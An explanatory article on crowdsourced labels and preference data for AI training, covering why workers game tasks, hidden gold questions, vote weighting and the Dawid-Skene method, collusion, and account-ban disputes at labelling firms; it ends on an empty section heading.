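# Crowd-Sourced Human Feedback and Gaming: Incentives, Policing and Label Quality

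## How crowds supply labels and votes, and why some participants game them

Crowdsourcing means handing a job to a large group of people, most of them strangers, through an open call. AI developers use it to gather the judgements and examples their systems learn from. People might mark which photographs contain a bicycle, decide which of two chatbot replies is better, or show a robot arm how to pick up a sweet. Companies and universities buy much of this work on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do short tasks for small sums. Some projects use only volunteers. Anyone who supplies these inputs is a participant, and a participant who does it for money is a worker. The requester is the person or organisation that collects the inputs and sets the rules.

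A requester sees the answers but cannot directly observe the thought behind them, and some participants exploit this. Gaming means collecting a system's rewards, or steering its result, without giving the honest judgement the requester wants.

### From a click to a trained system

Crowds supply four main kinds of input. A label describes one item ("this comment is abusive"). A preference label records which of two outputs or behaviours a person judges better. A vote is a choice that counts towards a ranking or a decision, as when a public website ranks chatbots by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous ones. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. For *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot near a university café and let anyone control it. Over 200 volunteers produced more than 800 recorded episodes.

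Preference labels affect the finished AI system indirectly, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure in three stages. First, participants compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Next, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those marks. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model until its responses score highly with the reward model.

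The reward model gives every response a number, r. To connect the numbers with people's choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but this method depends on the same labels.

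The formula shows that careless labels shrink the gap between two responses' scores, while labels that all favor the same response can reverse their order. Suppose 90% of careful people prefer A, which corresponds to a lead of about 2.2 points. If one label in five is a coin toss, A's recorded share falls to 82% and its lead to about 1.5. Now suppose only 60% of careful people prefer A. With one coin toss in five, A still gets 58% of the labels. But if that fifth comes from people who always mark B, A gets 48%, and the reward model scores B above A.

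### Four motives for gaming

The most common reason for gaming is probably that careful work takes longer and often pays no more. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, documents a case in which requesters hired Mechanical Turk workers to mark each post as for Brexit, against it or neither. They admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. Even so, agreement between workers in the first two batches of 1,000 posts was 0.746 and 0.710, below the roughly 0.80 the requesters had expected. When they checked the answers by hand, they found several prolific workers who had not read the posts and were clicking at random or by a fixed rule. The approval requirement had given little protection because many requesters avoid rejecting work for fear of bad reviews on the sites where workers rate them. Workers who don't read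 the posts also finish more tasks, so a few of them can supply a large share of the labels.

Other participants want to earn more than one honest person could. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes lazy individuals from Sybil attackers, who each run many accounts and enter them all for the same tasks. Friends who share answers can do much the same. In both cases the requester loses a common safeguard, giving one question to several people and keeping the majority's answer. If one person controls three of the five accounts that answer a question, that person can decide the majority answer. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) lists collusion as the known weakness of this method.

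Some people misreport their preferences to influence the result, perhaps because they want a favourite chatbot to top a ranking or a model to take their side of an argument. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2013) uses game theory to analyse competitions between crowds and concludes that malicious behaviour should be the norm. In its model, making attacks more expensive didn't deter them and left everyone worse off. This theoretical result concerns contests, where one side gains when the other fails, so it may not apply to ordinary paid labelling.

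Some participants game these systems for amusement. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022 to improve it using the conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper on the system, reports that three crowd workers judged each message in a sample of users' messages. By majority vote, they rated 31% of the messages bad, and 42% of the bad ones were rude or inappropriate. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. A later paper on the same deployment, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), classifies about 29% of some 2.5 million human messages as part of adversarial conversations. Trolls can also corrupt the feedback. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) models users who mark every message safe, or every message unsafe, whatever it contains.

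Participants' motives are partly guesswork. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a chat assistant whose replies came from paid workers. Its developers sorted the troublemakers by behavior, into spammers, flirters and senders of inappropriate messages, but could not see their motives. The messages got through because, to keep response times short, the system let a worker reply without anyone's approval when only one or two workers were available. Motive matters for the remedy, because withholding pay won't deter a troll who earns nothing and may not deter someone who badly wants a particular winner and would lose only a few cents.

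### Honest error, honest disagreement and noise

Many labels that look bad come from people who are trying. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, where somebody chose a label for an invalid reason (a misread instruction, a faulty interface, sloppiness), from human label variation, where the task is ambiguous or a matter of taste. Sloppiness is hard to separate from gaming, because a tired worker at the end of a shift and a worker who decided at the start not to read can submit identical answers.

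Raters make errors even when they aren't cheating, and these errors often lean in one direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions that longer answers look more helpful and that people pick fluent wrong answers over halting right ones. People's judgements are also less firm than one might think. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 participants compare chatbot responses and then explain their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one for its accuracy, although it described Lucifer as a planet. Some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, and the experiment doesn't prove that their first choices were arbitrary.

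Ghafouri and colleagues consider participants who answer without having an opinion, which is different from making an error or disagreeing. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When they are asked the same question months later, they answer almost at random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent participants from two datasets of judgements on AI responses, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

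Real disagreement is common too. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two preference datasets and found that participants disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They attributed over three quarters of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental health specialists who also disagreed about AI responses, because they held different clinical philosophies. Even so, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out, the usual practice is to pool everyone's judgements and fit a single reward to them.

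Researchers count all of this as noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives a range that later papers often repeat, with 20 to 40% of preference pairs contradicting some ground truth, such as an expert's choice. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran error-flagging software over five widely used datasets and found noise rates from 1.44% to 47.77%. The rate was 38.97% for HH-RLHF, a large collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, but 3.58% for HelpSteer, which also came from human participants. These rates are only software estimates, and they vary too widely for a single cited noise rate to mean much.

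The noise rate is a poor measure of cheating. It is 25% if everyone is careful and agrees with the expert three times out of four, and also if half the answers are coin tosses and the rest are perfect. In a table compiled by Gao and colleagues, labels from AI systems, which don't gain money or free time by cheating, have noise rates similar to those from human workers. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences in two sets of robot-hand recordings contradicted the programmed reward 60% and 55% of the time. Random clicking would give about 50%, so it is more likely that people were judging the movements by some standard other than the programmed one.

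Label noise does harm whatever its origin, though the harm grows slowly at first. Gao and colleagues deliberately corrupted simulated preferences, trained a language model on them that was very small by present standards, and measured how often its responses beat those of the untrained starting point. Each further ten percentage points of noise lowered that win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise. More worryingly, Wu found that the damage can be hard to detect. Swapping 10% of labels reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which few quality audits would notice. But the margin by which the model scored preferred responses above rejected ones shrank as noise increased, and had halved by the time 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

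### When careful work pays

A short calculation shows when a worker who wants to save effort does better by answering honestly. Suppose the worker gets the same basic pay for every answer, and the requester checks a fraction a of the answers, for instance by hiding gold questions, whose answers the requester already knows. The worker can't tell which answers will be checked. A careful answer is right with probability p and a careless one with probability g. Care costs the worker c, the money value of the extra time and attention. The stake S is how much better off the worker is for passing a check than for failing it, whether through a bonus gained or a penalty avoided.

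Leaving out the basic pay, a careful answer is worth a × p × S − c on average, and a careless one a × g × S. Care is worth more when

a × S × (p − g) > c

This is the effort condition. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) derives a similar threshold, the lowest rate of spot checks that makes honest effort a worker's best strategy whatever other workers do.

Suppose a requester checks one answer in ten, so a = 0.1. Careful workers are right 90% of the time, so p = 0.9. Careless workers guess at random between two options, so g = 0.5. Liu, Wang and colleagues model inattentive workers the same way. If care costs 4 cents an answer, then a × (p − g) = 0.04, and the stake has to exceed 4 cents divided by 0.04, or $1. That is 25 times the cost of care, because the requester checks only some of the answers and random guesses pass half the checks.

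Suppose that failing a check closes the worker's account. For a worker who expects to earn another $5 through the account, a careless answer costs 25 cents on average. A careful answer costs 9 cents, made up of 4 cents of effort and an average loss of 5 cents from failing checks despite the effort, so this worker does better by being careful. For a worker who can replace the account for 50 cents, a careless answer costs 2.5 cents and a careful one 4.5, so it pays to click at random and buy a new account now and then. The requester would have to check more than one answer in five to make careful work the better choice for this second worker, but only more than one in fifty for the first. The threat of dismissal disciplines only people who would lose something by it, which is why cheap duplicate accounts and careless answers tend to be the same problem.

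Preference labels make the condition harder to meet because p is lower. Wu cites a 63% agreement rate between researchers and crowd workers in HH-RLHF. If a requester checked workers against a researcher's choice and careful workers matched it 63% of the time, p − g would shrink from 0.4 to 0.13 and the stake would have to exceed about $3.08. The true figure for careful workers may be higher, since some of the workers behind that 63% were presumably not careful. Liu and colleagues find the same difficulty in a statistical analysis. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 of a worker's labels to judge that worker's commitment with reasonable confidence, even under generous assumptions.

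The condition leaves a good deal out. Workers can take a moderate amount of care, and many are honest without calculating whether it benefits them. A worker who passes the task to a language model spends almost no effort and may still pass the checks. If somebody wants a particular result, their gain from a false label must be added to c on the right-hand side. For an unpaid volunteer, S is often zero, so the condition holds only if c is negative, meaning that the volunteer enjoys working carefully. This is plausible, since people eagerly do difficult things in games.

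### Policing and incentive design

Requesters have two broad responses, policing and incentive design. Policing means finding bad inputs or participants and then punishing, excluding, outvoting or replacing them. *Brexit Means Brexit* threw out the careless workers' labels, had the posts labelled again and restricted later batches to an approved list. Incentive design means choosing tasks, scores and payments so that honest effort is the participant's best choice. In the café experiment of Mirchandani and colleagues, visitors had to steer the robot to a sweet to get it, and a successful attempt gave the researchers the recording they wanted.

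Most real systems combine incentives with policing. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract with a basic wage and a bonus for workers who pass hidden checks, so policing determines who receives the incentive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) compares payments based on known answers with payments based on how well a worker's reports correlate with other people's. Even an outright ban works partly as an incentive, at least for a worker with $5 to lose, and an approved list gives workers a reason to keep their place on it. Incentives also depend on policing. In the model of Liu and colleagues, more numerous or more informative checks bring a bonus scheme closer to the results a requester could get if effort were visible.

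## Catching careless and dishonest workers with hidden test questions

Hidden gold questions are a common way to police paid workers. Suppose a requester needs people to mark thousands of online comments as abusive or harmless. An expert first decides the right answers for a few dozen comments, which become the gold questions. The requester mixes these into the ordinary work and sets a pass mark. Someone who marks a hundred comments might answer ten gold questions and need to get eight right. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments and a checklist* (2021) treats three details as essential to describing such a test: how the requester chose the gold questions, how often they appear and what threshold the requester uses to filter out workers.

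When a worker fails, the requester can discard the labels, withhold pay, ban the account, or do any combination of these. Discarding the labels is enough to protect the data. Withholding pay and banning accounts also raise the stake in the effort condition, but they do more harm to an honest worker who is failed by mistake. A requester who is unsure about a worker can pay for the labels and leave them out of the dataset.

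Requesters also watch for signs of gaming, such as very short response times, long runs of the same answer and several accounts with the same payment details. The 2018 survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* lists many other checks, including entry tests, reviews by experts or fellow workers, and collusion detection. An entry test is of little use if the person who passed it then sells the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work, which pays much better in Europe than in poorer countries.

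None of these signals proves anything on its own. Some people read fast. A long run of "harmless" labels is correct if most of the comments are harmless, and a married couple may share a bank account. The signals are more useful for deciding whom to test further than whom to ban.

### How a fair test excludes honest workers

Take ten gold questions with two possible answers each and a pass mark of eight. A worker who gets each question right with probability p passes with probability

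P(pass) = 45 × p^8 × (1 − p)^2 + 10 × p^9 × (1 − p) + p^10

The terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, exactly nine and all ten questions right. There are 45 ways to pick the two questions the worker misses. A worker who guesses (p = 0.5) passes 5.5% of the time. A careful worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93.0% of the time and fails 7.0%.

This test works well for the requester. Among 1,000 workers of whom 100 guess, it excludes about 95 guessers, which cuts their share of the crowd from one in ten to less than one in a hundred. But it also excludes about 63 of the 900 honest workers, so four in ten of the people who lose their accounts did nothing wrong.

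The pass mark and the number of questions change these figures a great deal:

| Pass mark | Guesser passes | 90%-accurate worker fails | Guessers excluded (of 100) | Honest workers excluded (of 900) | Honest share of those excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17.2% | 1.3% | 83 | 12 | 12% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 95 | 63 | 40% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 26.4% | 99 | 238 | 71% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 98 | 10 | 9% |

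If the pass mark rises from eight to nine, four more guessers are caught, but roughly 175 more honest workers lose their accounts. Using twenty questions instead of ten reduces both kinds of error but doubles the testing.

The share of excluded workers who are honest also depends on how common guessing is. If only 20 of the 1,000 workers guess, the eight-out-of-ten test excludes 19 guessers and 69 honest workers, so nearly four in five exclusions are mistakes. A requester who has already removed most of the guessers and keeps using the same kind of test will therefore mostly exclude honest workers. If workers face a new test every month and are banned after one failure, about 52% of the 90%-accurate workers will be banned within ten months.

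A second chance fixes most of this. Suppose workers who fail answer another ten gold questions, and the requester bans only those who fail again. The requester then bans about 89 guessers instead of 95, but only four honest workers instead of 63. This works because the honest workers in this example failed through bad luck. It helps much less when someone fails because the gold answer is wrong or because they disagree with the expert.

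### Why requesters can't just add more gold questions

Each gold question takes an expert time to prepare and a worker time to answer, even though the requester already knows the answer. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) gives both as reasons to look for other methods. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) offers a rule of thumb for requesters who judge workers by gold questions alone, which is that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels each worker supplies. A worker who supplies 400 labels would then answer 20 gold questions, or 5% of the work, while one who supplies 25 would answer five, or 20%. Screening therefore takes up a larger share of the work in crowds where most people supply only a few labels.

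Spending less on the experts is risky. If one of the ten gold answers is wrong and careful workers always "miss" it, the failure rate for 90%-accurate workers rises from 7.0% to 22.5%. The failure rate for guessers stays the same, since they are as likely to match a wrong answer as a right one.

Gold questions also become less effective when the pool is small, because the same questions recur and workers learn to recognise them. Requesters can generate some kinds of gold question by computer program, which makes a larger pool affordable. Even so, Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that a group of colluding workers can exploit the limited size of a gold set to identify the gold questions. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the questions they knew to be gold but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their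 work rose. Workers who collude to do as little as possible might behave differently.

### Choosing gold questions for preference labels

Preference labels are harder to check because a worker who disagrees with the expert about two decent chatbot replies may be just as careful. If careful workers match the expert only 63% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a test that requires eight matches out of ten would exclude 78% of them.

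In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues test workers only on pairs where nearly everyone would agree. If careful people would split evenly on a pair, a thoughtful choice can't be distinguished from a random one. Their example of a pair to avoid is two long, similar answers about the history of the bed. They also want the test questions to have the same format as the ordinary ones, so that workers treat both alike.

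To find suitable pairs without having experts read thousands of them, Liu and colleagues use a reward model. For each pair, the model estimates the probability P that people prefer response A to response B. The certainty of the pair is the distance of P from one half:

certainty = |P − 1/2|

The requester ranks all the pairs by the model's certainty and takes the top few as candidate gold questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts then review these and remove any that are unsuitable. The team tested the method on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's prediction matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of pairs it was most certain about.

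The experts are needed because a reward model learns from earlier labels. Its predictions are confident where earlier labellers agreed, even if they agreed because of a shared bad habit, such as preferring the longer answer. If the model alone chose the gold questions, a worker who noticed that the longer answer was wrong could be penalised.

Liu and colleagues then use the gold answers to estimate how committed each worker is. In one version of their model, a worker pays attention to a fraction θ of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest. If attentive people always get the gold questions right, the expected share of correct answers is

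θ + (1 − θ)/2

So the best estimate of θ for a worker who gets 80% right is 0.6. The requester compares this estimate with a threshold and pays a bonus if the worker passes. With ten gold questions, the estimate is very rough, with a standard error of about 0.25 for this worker. With a hundred, the standard error is 0.08. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, far more than most short jobs have room for.

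Adding gold questions also reduces chance failures less than standard statistical calculations predict, because workers adapt. If a worker's effort stayed fixed at a level above the threshold, the chance of an unlucky failure would shrink exponentially as the number of gold questions, n, grew. But workers who are almost certain to pass can be a little less careful and still expect to pass, so their effort drifts down towards the threshold, where the result remains uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that a requester who adjusts the contract to keep effort at the desired level can make the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrink in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and that no contract can guarantee a faster rate. At that rate, going from 10 gold questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 4.5.

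In a small experiment accompanying this theory, Liu and colleagues recruited 90 workers on Prolific and showed each of them nine pairs of chatbot responses to questions about things like smuggling weapons or cyberbullying a classmate. Workers had to choose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and a worker who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 workers, the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs that the reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, an attention check common in survey research.

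Liu and colleagues then compared workers' accuracy on the other seven pairs. Workers who passed the ordinary-looking gold questions were right 92.2% of the time, and those who failed them were right 81.1% of the time, a gap of 11.1 points. For the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7.0 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions better distinguish good workers from bad ones.

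This conclusion is plausible, but the data hardly support it. Each group supplied only 315 answers to the seven scored pairs. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and the standard error of that difference would be more than five points even in the most precise case, where half the workers in each group passed and half failed. One of the instructed checks was also flawed. Its added sentence told workers to choose a response explaining how to humiliate a former partner on social media, although their task was to pick the safer response, so a worker who failed the check may have been following the main instructions.

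The method's two requirements also conflict, because the pairs with the most certain answers are the easiest to judge and so take little effort. In the experiment, the reward model gave the preferred response in both gold pairs a probability above 99.99%. A worker who reads just closely enough to spot a blatantly bad response will pass, and can still click at random when both responses are reasonable, which is when a developer most needs human judgement. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the seven scored pairs also had fairly clear answers.

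Easy questions also don't fully protect people with unusual but honest opinions. One ordinary pair in the experiment concerned ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. The first response says there are no legal ways, and the second mentions public-domain works and fair dealing. A librarian might honestly consider the second response both harmless and more accurate. If that pair were a gold question with the first response as its answer, the librarian would look careless. When a requester excludes enough people like this, the remaining workers agree with one another more often, and the labels appear to have improved.

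### Spam and disputed bans at AI-training companies

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, runs the platform Outlier, where more than 900,000 freelancers write and rate material for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. Reports about the company describe both of the errors in the worked example, on a much larger scale. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and summarised by Futurism, experts were supposed to do the work in a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems, but during eleven months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and chatbot text. In many cases they still got paid.

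Scale AI also excluded people by mistake. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, journalists found spreadsheets that the company had left open to anyone with the link. Some marked individual contractors as "cheating", and others named contractors who had been "mistakenly banned".

Workers complain mostly about how exclusions happen. A petition to the company's leadership, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, claims that Outlier closed the accounts of hundreds of people who had followed its guidelines, without warning, explanation or any means of appeal, and kept the money they had earned. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, cites the news site Rest of World's finding that Outlier's terms let it hold payments during an investigation, withhold some or all of the balance if it decides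 that a worker broke the rules, and close an account at once for any reason.

In *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025), however, Scale AI announced that it had quadrupled its support team, given workers more detailed payment information and begun a trial that let them ask for more context on feedback about their tasks. During a US Labor Department investigation, SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company makes almost all payments on time and resolves more than 90% of payment inquiries within three days. Scale AI has also denied wrongdoing in a San Francisco case over workers' claims, in which a court has preliminarily approved a settlement.

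These reports don't show how often Outlier bans honest people. Hundreds of complaints from a workforce of hundreds of thousands could mean that its screening is very accurate, or that few of the people it excludes sign a petition. To find out, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of closed accounts.

Part of the dispute comes from the secrecy that hidden tests require. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for handing their work to AI tools. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes guidelines that forbid reviewers to tell workers why they suspect them, since workers who know the signs can hide them more easily. The guidelines also tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than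 rely on a single clue. The guidelines are sensible for catching cheats, but innocent workers can't answer a suspicion if they never hear the reason for it. Mercor, which supplies some of these contractors, says it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI, and one dismissed worker admitted doing so.

Careless work gets through there too. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

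Workers can also lose their accounts for reasons unrelated to their work. In 2024, many Mechanical Turk workers were locked out because of a problem with their Amazon payment accounts, which they blamed on a technical fault. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that the workers' group Turkopticon had collected 305 reports of suspensions by early September and could confirm only 146 reinstatements by publication. Amazon disputed the count, saying that the problem had affected a relatively small group and that it had since restored every account.

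Closer monitoring might reduce mistakes of both kinds, but it reduces workers' privacy. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI in four European countries. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that noyb alleges up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that workers must repeatedly submit identity documents and videos of their faces. Scale AI called the claims unfounded. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and ensure accurate payment, and that workers themselves switch on the screen-recording tool used on certain projects.

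Some of these companies pay in ways that encourage the carelessness they are trying to catch. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for the research collective DiPLab, learned from workers that the platform had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who slept for eight of those hours would have less than five minutes per task. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelancer described a project on which the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and workers got no pay for tasks that ran over, so a worker who read a difficult answer twice could lose the whole fee.

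## Pooling many inputs and discounting the bad ones

A requester can also keep careless workers and outvote them by paying five people to label each comment and using the majority's answer. This costs five times as much per comment but needs no expert answers. For numerical ratings, the requester can take the median, which one extreme rating barely changes.

### What a majority vote can absorb

Suppose each of the five workers is right 70% of the time, and that they err independently, so one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

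P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.84

The majority of three such workers would be right 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven 92%. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) traces the rigorous study of majority voting to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about it in 1785. More voters help only if each is right more than half the time. If a chatbot reply is fluent but false, and each worker has a 40% chance of judging it correctly, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

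Now suppose two of the five workers stop reading and choose their answers by coin toss. The majority is then right 72% of the time. If the requester knew who they were and ignored them, the majority of the remaining three would be right 78% of the time. The coin-tossers therefore lower the majority's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and ignoring them recovers about half of that.

Two workers who collude on the wrong answer do far more damage than two who toss coins, because coin-tossers often cancel each other out or happen to vote for the right answer. All three honest workers have to be right to outvote the colluders, which happens 0.7^3 = 34% of the time. A single honest worker would be right 70% of the time, about twice as often.

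Dependence between workers makes the majority answer less accurate even when nobody wants a wrong answer. If one of five 70%-accurate workers copies another, the majority is right 78% of the time, so the requester pays for five answers but gets the accuracy of three independent workers. If one person runs two of the five accounts and enters the result of the same coin toss in both, the majority is right 66% of the time, compared with 72% if the two accounts used separate coin tosses.

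### How much each vote should count

Ignoring a coin-tosser is a special case of a more general rule. If a worker is right with probability p, the requester should multiply that worker's vote by

w = log(p/(1 − p))

and choose the answer with the larger total. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 for a worker who is right 50% of the time, 0.41 for 60%, 0.85 for 70% and 2.20 for 90%. A 90%-accurate worker therefore outweighs two 70%-accurate workers but not three, and outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. Someone who is right only 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so their vote counts in favour of the other answer.

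The formula follows from how strongly each vote supports an answer. Suppose abusive and harmless comments are equally common. A worker with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to say "abusive" about an abusive comment as about a harmless one. If workers err independently, the requester can multiply these ratios to get the odds that the comment is abusive. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of votes.

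*Consistency of weighted majority votes* credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that weighting votes by log-odds is the best possible rule when the requester knows every worker's accuracy. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves the result by pairing each pattern of right and wrong votes with its opposite. The requester sees only which workers voted together and can't tell the two patterns apart, so any rule gets one of them wrong. The best rule therefore chooses the more probable pattern, as log-odds weighting does.

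The proof requires a single right answer and, as *Towards Group Learning* (2022) states explicitly, independent votes. It also requires the workers' true accuracies, which requesters have to estimate. A 90%-accurate worker has a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten gold questions right. If the requester estimates this worker's accuracy at 100%, the worker's weight is infinite and their vote overrides everyone else's combined. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each worker's record, which lowers this worker's weight to 2.40.

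### Estimating reliability without known answers

Requesters can estimate these accuracies without any gold questions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where several doctors may have noted down different things and nobody knows the truth. Applied to comments, it works like this:

1. Guess the true labels, for instance by taking the majority answer for each comment.
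2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate each worker's error rates. Of the comments that seem to be abusive, what share did this worker mark as abusive? What share of the seemingly harmless ones? Estimate how common each label is, too.
3. Re-estimate the labels. For each possible label, start with how common it is, then multiply by the chance that each worker would have answered as they did if that label were true. Scale the results so that they add up to one.
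4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The manual page for Toloka's software library, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, calls estimating the labels the E-step and estimating the error rates the M-step. Dawid and Skene call the procedure a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable.

The earlier example of three 70%-accurate workers and two coin-tossers can show how this picks out careless workers. Suppose the five label a very large number of comments, half of them abusive. To keep the arithmetic short, each worker has a single accuracy instead of separate error rates for abusive and harmless comments.

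The procedure starts with the majority answers, 72% of which are right. Honest workers match them 74% of the time and coin-tossers 66%, a figure that overstates the coin-tossers' accuracy because their own votes help decide the majority. These estimates give each honest worker a weight of 1.03 and each coin-tosser a weight of 0.65. If both coin-tossers side with one honest worker, the three still outvote the other two honest workers, by 2.34 to 2.07. But the procedure treats their answer as only 57% likely to be right, so it counts for less in the next round of estimates.

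In that round, the honest workers' estimated accuracy is 71% and the coin-tossers' is 59%. The weights are now 0.88 and 0.35, so in the same split the two honest workers win by 1.75 to 1.58. From then on, the coin-tossers can't overturn an honest majority. The pooled labels are 78% right, as accurate as if the requester had ignored the coin-tossers from the start.

The full method can also overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to the first of two categories and 80% to the second. Two workers choose the first category and a third, more accurate worker chooses the second. Given these workers' error rates, the method assigns the second category a probability of 89%. That is partly because the second category is more common, but its probability would still be 66% if both were equally common.

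Separate error rates for each category also expose a kind of spam that a single accuracy figure can miss. Suppose 90% of the comments are abusive, and a worker marks 90% of comments as abusive at random. This worker is right 82% of the time, but is just as likely to mark a harmless comment as abusive as an abusive one. Their answers therefore give no information about the comments and cancel out in the multiplication of step 3. A worker with a consistent bias can still be useful. If somebody marks nearly everything as abusive, their rare "harmless" label is strong evidence that a comment is harmless.

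Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on sentences in which workers had to pick the intended meaning of a word. They bought up to 25 labels for each sentence, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. For most sentences the method gave a confident answer, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. The model's confidence is only as reliable as its assumptions, though, and they warn that it can't separate true labels from false ones if too many workers are adversarial. They found no sign of adversarial labelling in their own data.

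### Collusion turns the weights against honest workers

In a small group, even two bad workers can be too many. The table shows how often the pooled label is right when three workers are honest and 70% accurate, first with equal votes and then after the same simplified version of Dawid and Skene's procedure.

| The other two workers | Equal votes | After estimating reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Are honest and 70% accurate | 84% | 84% |
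| Each toss their own coin | 72% | 78% |
| Both follow one coin toss | 66% | 50% |
| Both always give the wrong answer | 34% | 0% |

Weighting reduces the damage from independent coin-tossers but increases the damage from both kinds of coordination. When two accounts follow one coin toss, they need only one more vote to form a majority, so they match the majority 82% of the time, while the honest workers match it only 69% of the time. The procedure therefore scores the pair as more reliable and gives its two votes a combined weight of 2.97, against 2.33 for all three honest workers. As a result, the pair decides every label, and the labels are no better than a coin toss.

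The pair that always lies also has a higher estimate than the honest workers at the start, 66% to 64%. After another round the estimates are 62% for the liars and 55% for the honest workers, and the two liars outweigh the other three on every comment.

These are extreme cases, since few colluders coordinate on everything. In a crowd of hundreds, the requester can also assign workers at random so that two accomplices seldom label the same comment, though someone who controls many accounts can undo that protection. A few gold questions help more than further statistics would, because the pair that shares a coin toss gets about half of them right and the pair that lies gets all of them wrong, however well each pair agrees.

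### Legion: a crowd at one keyboard

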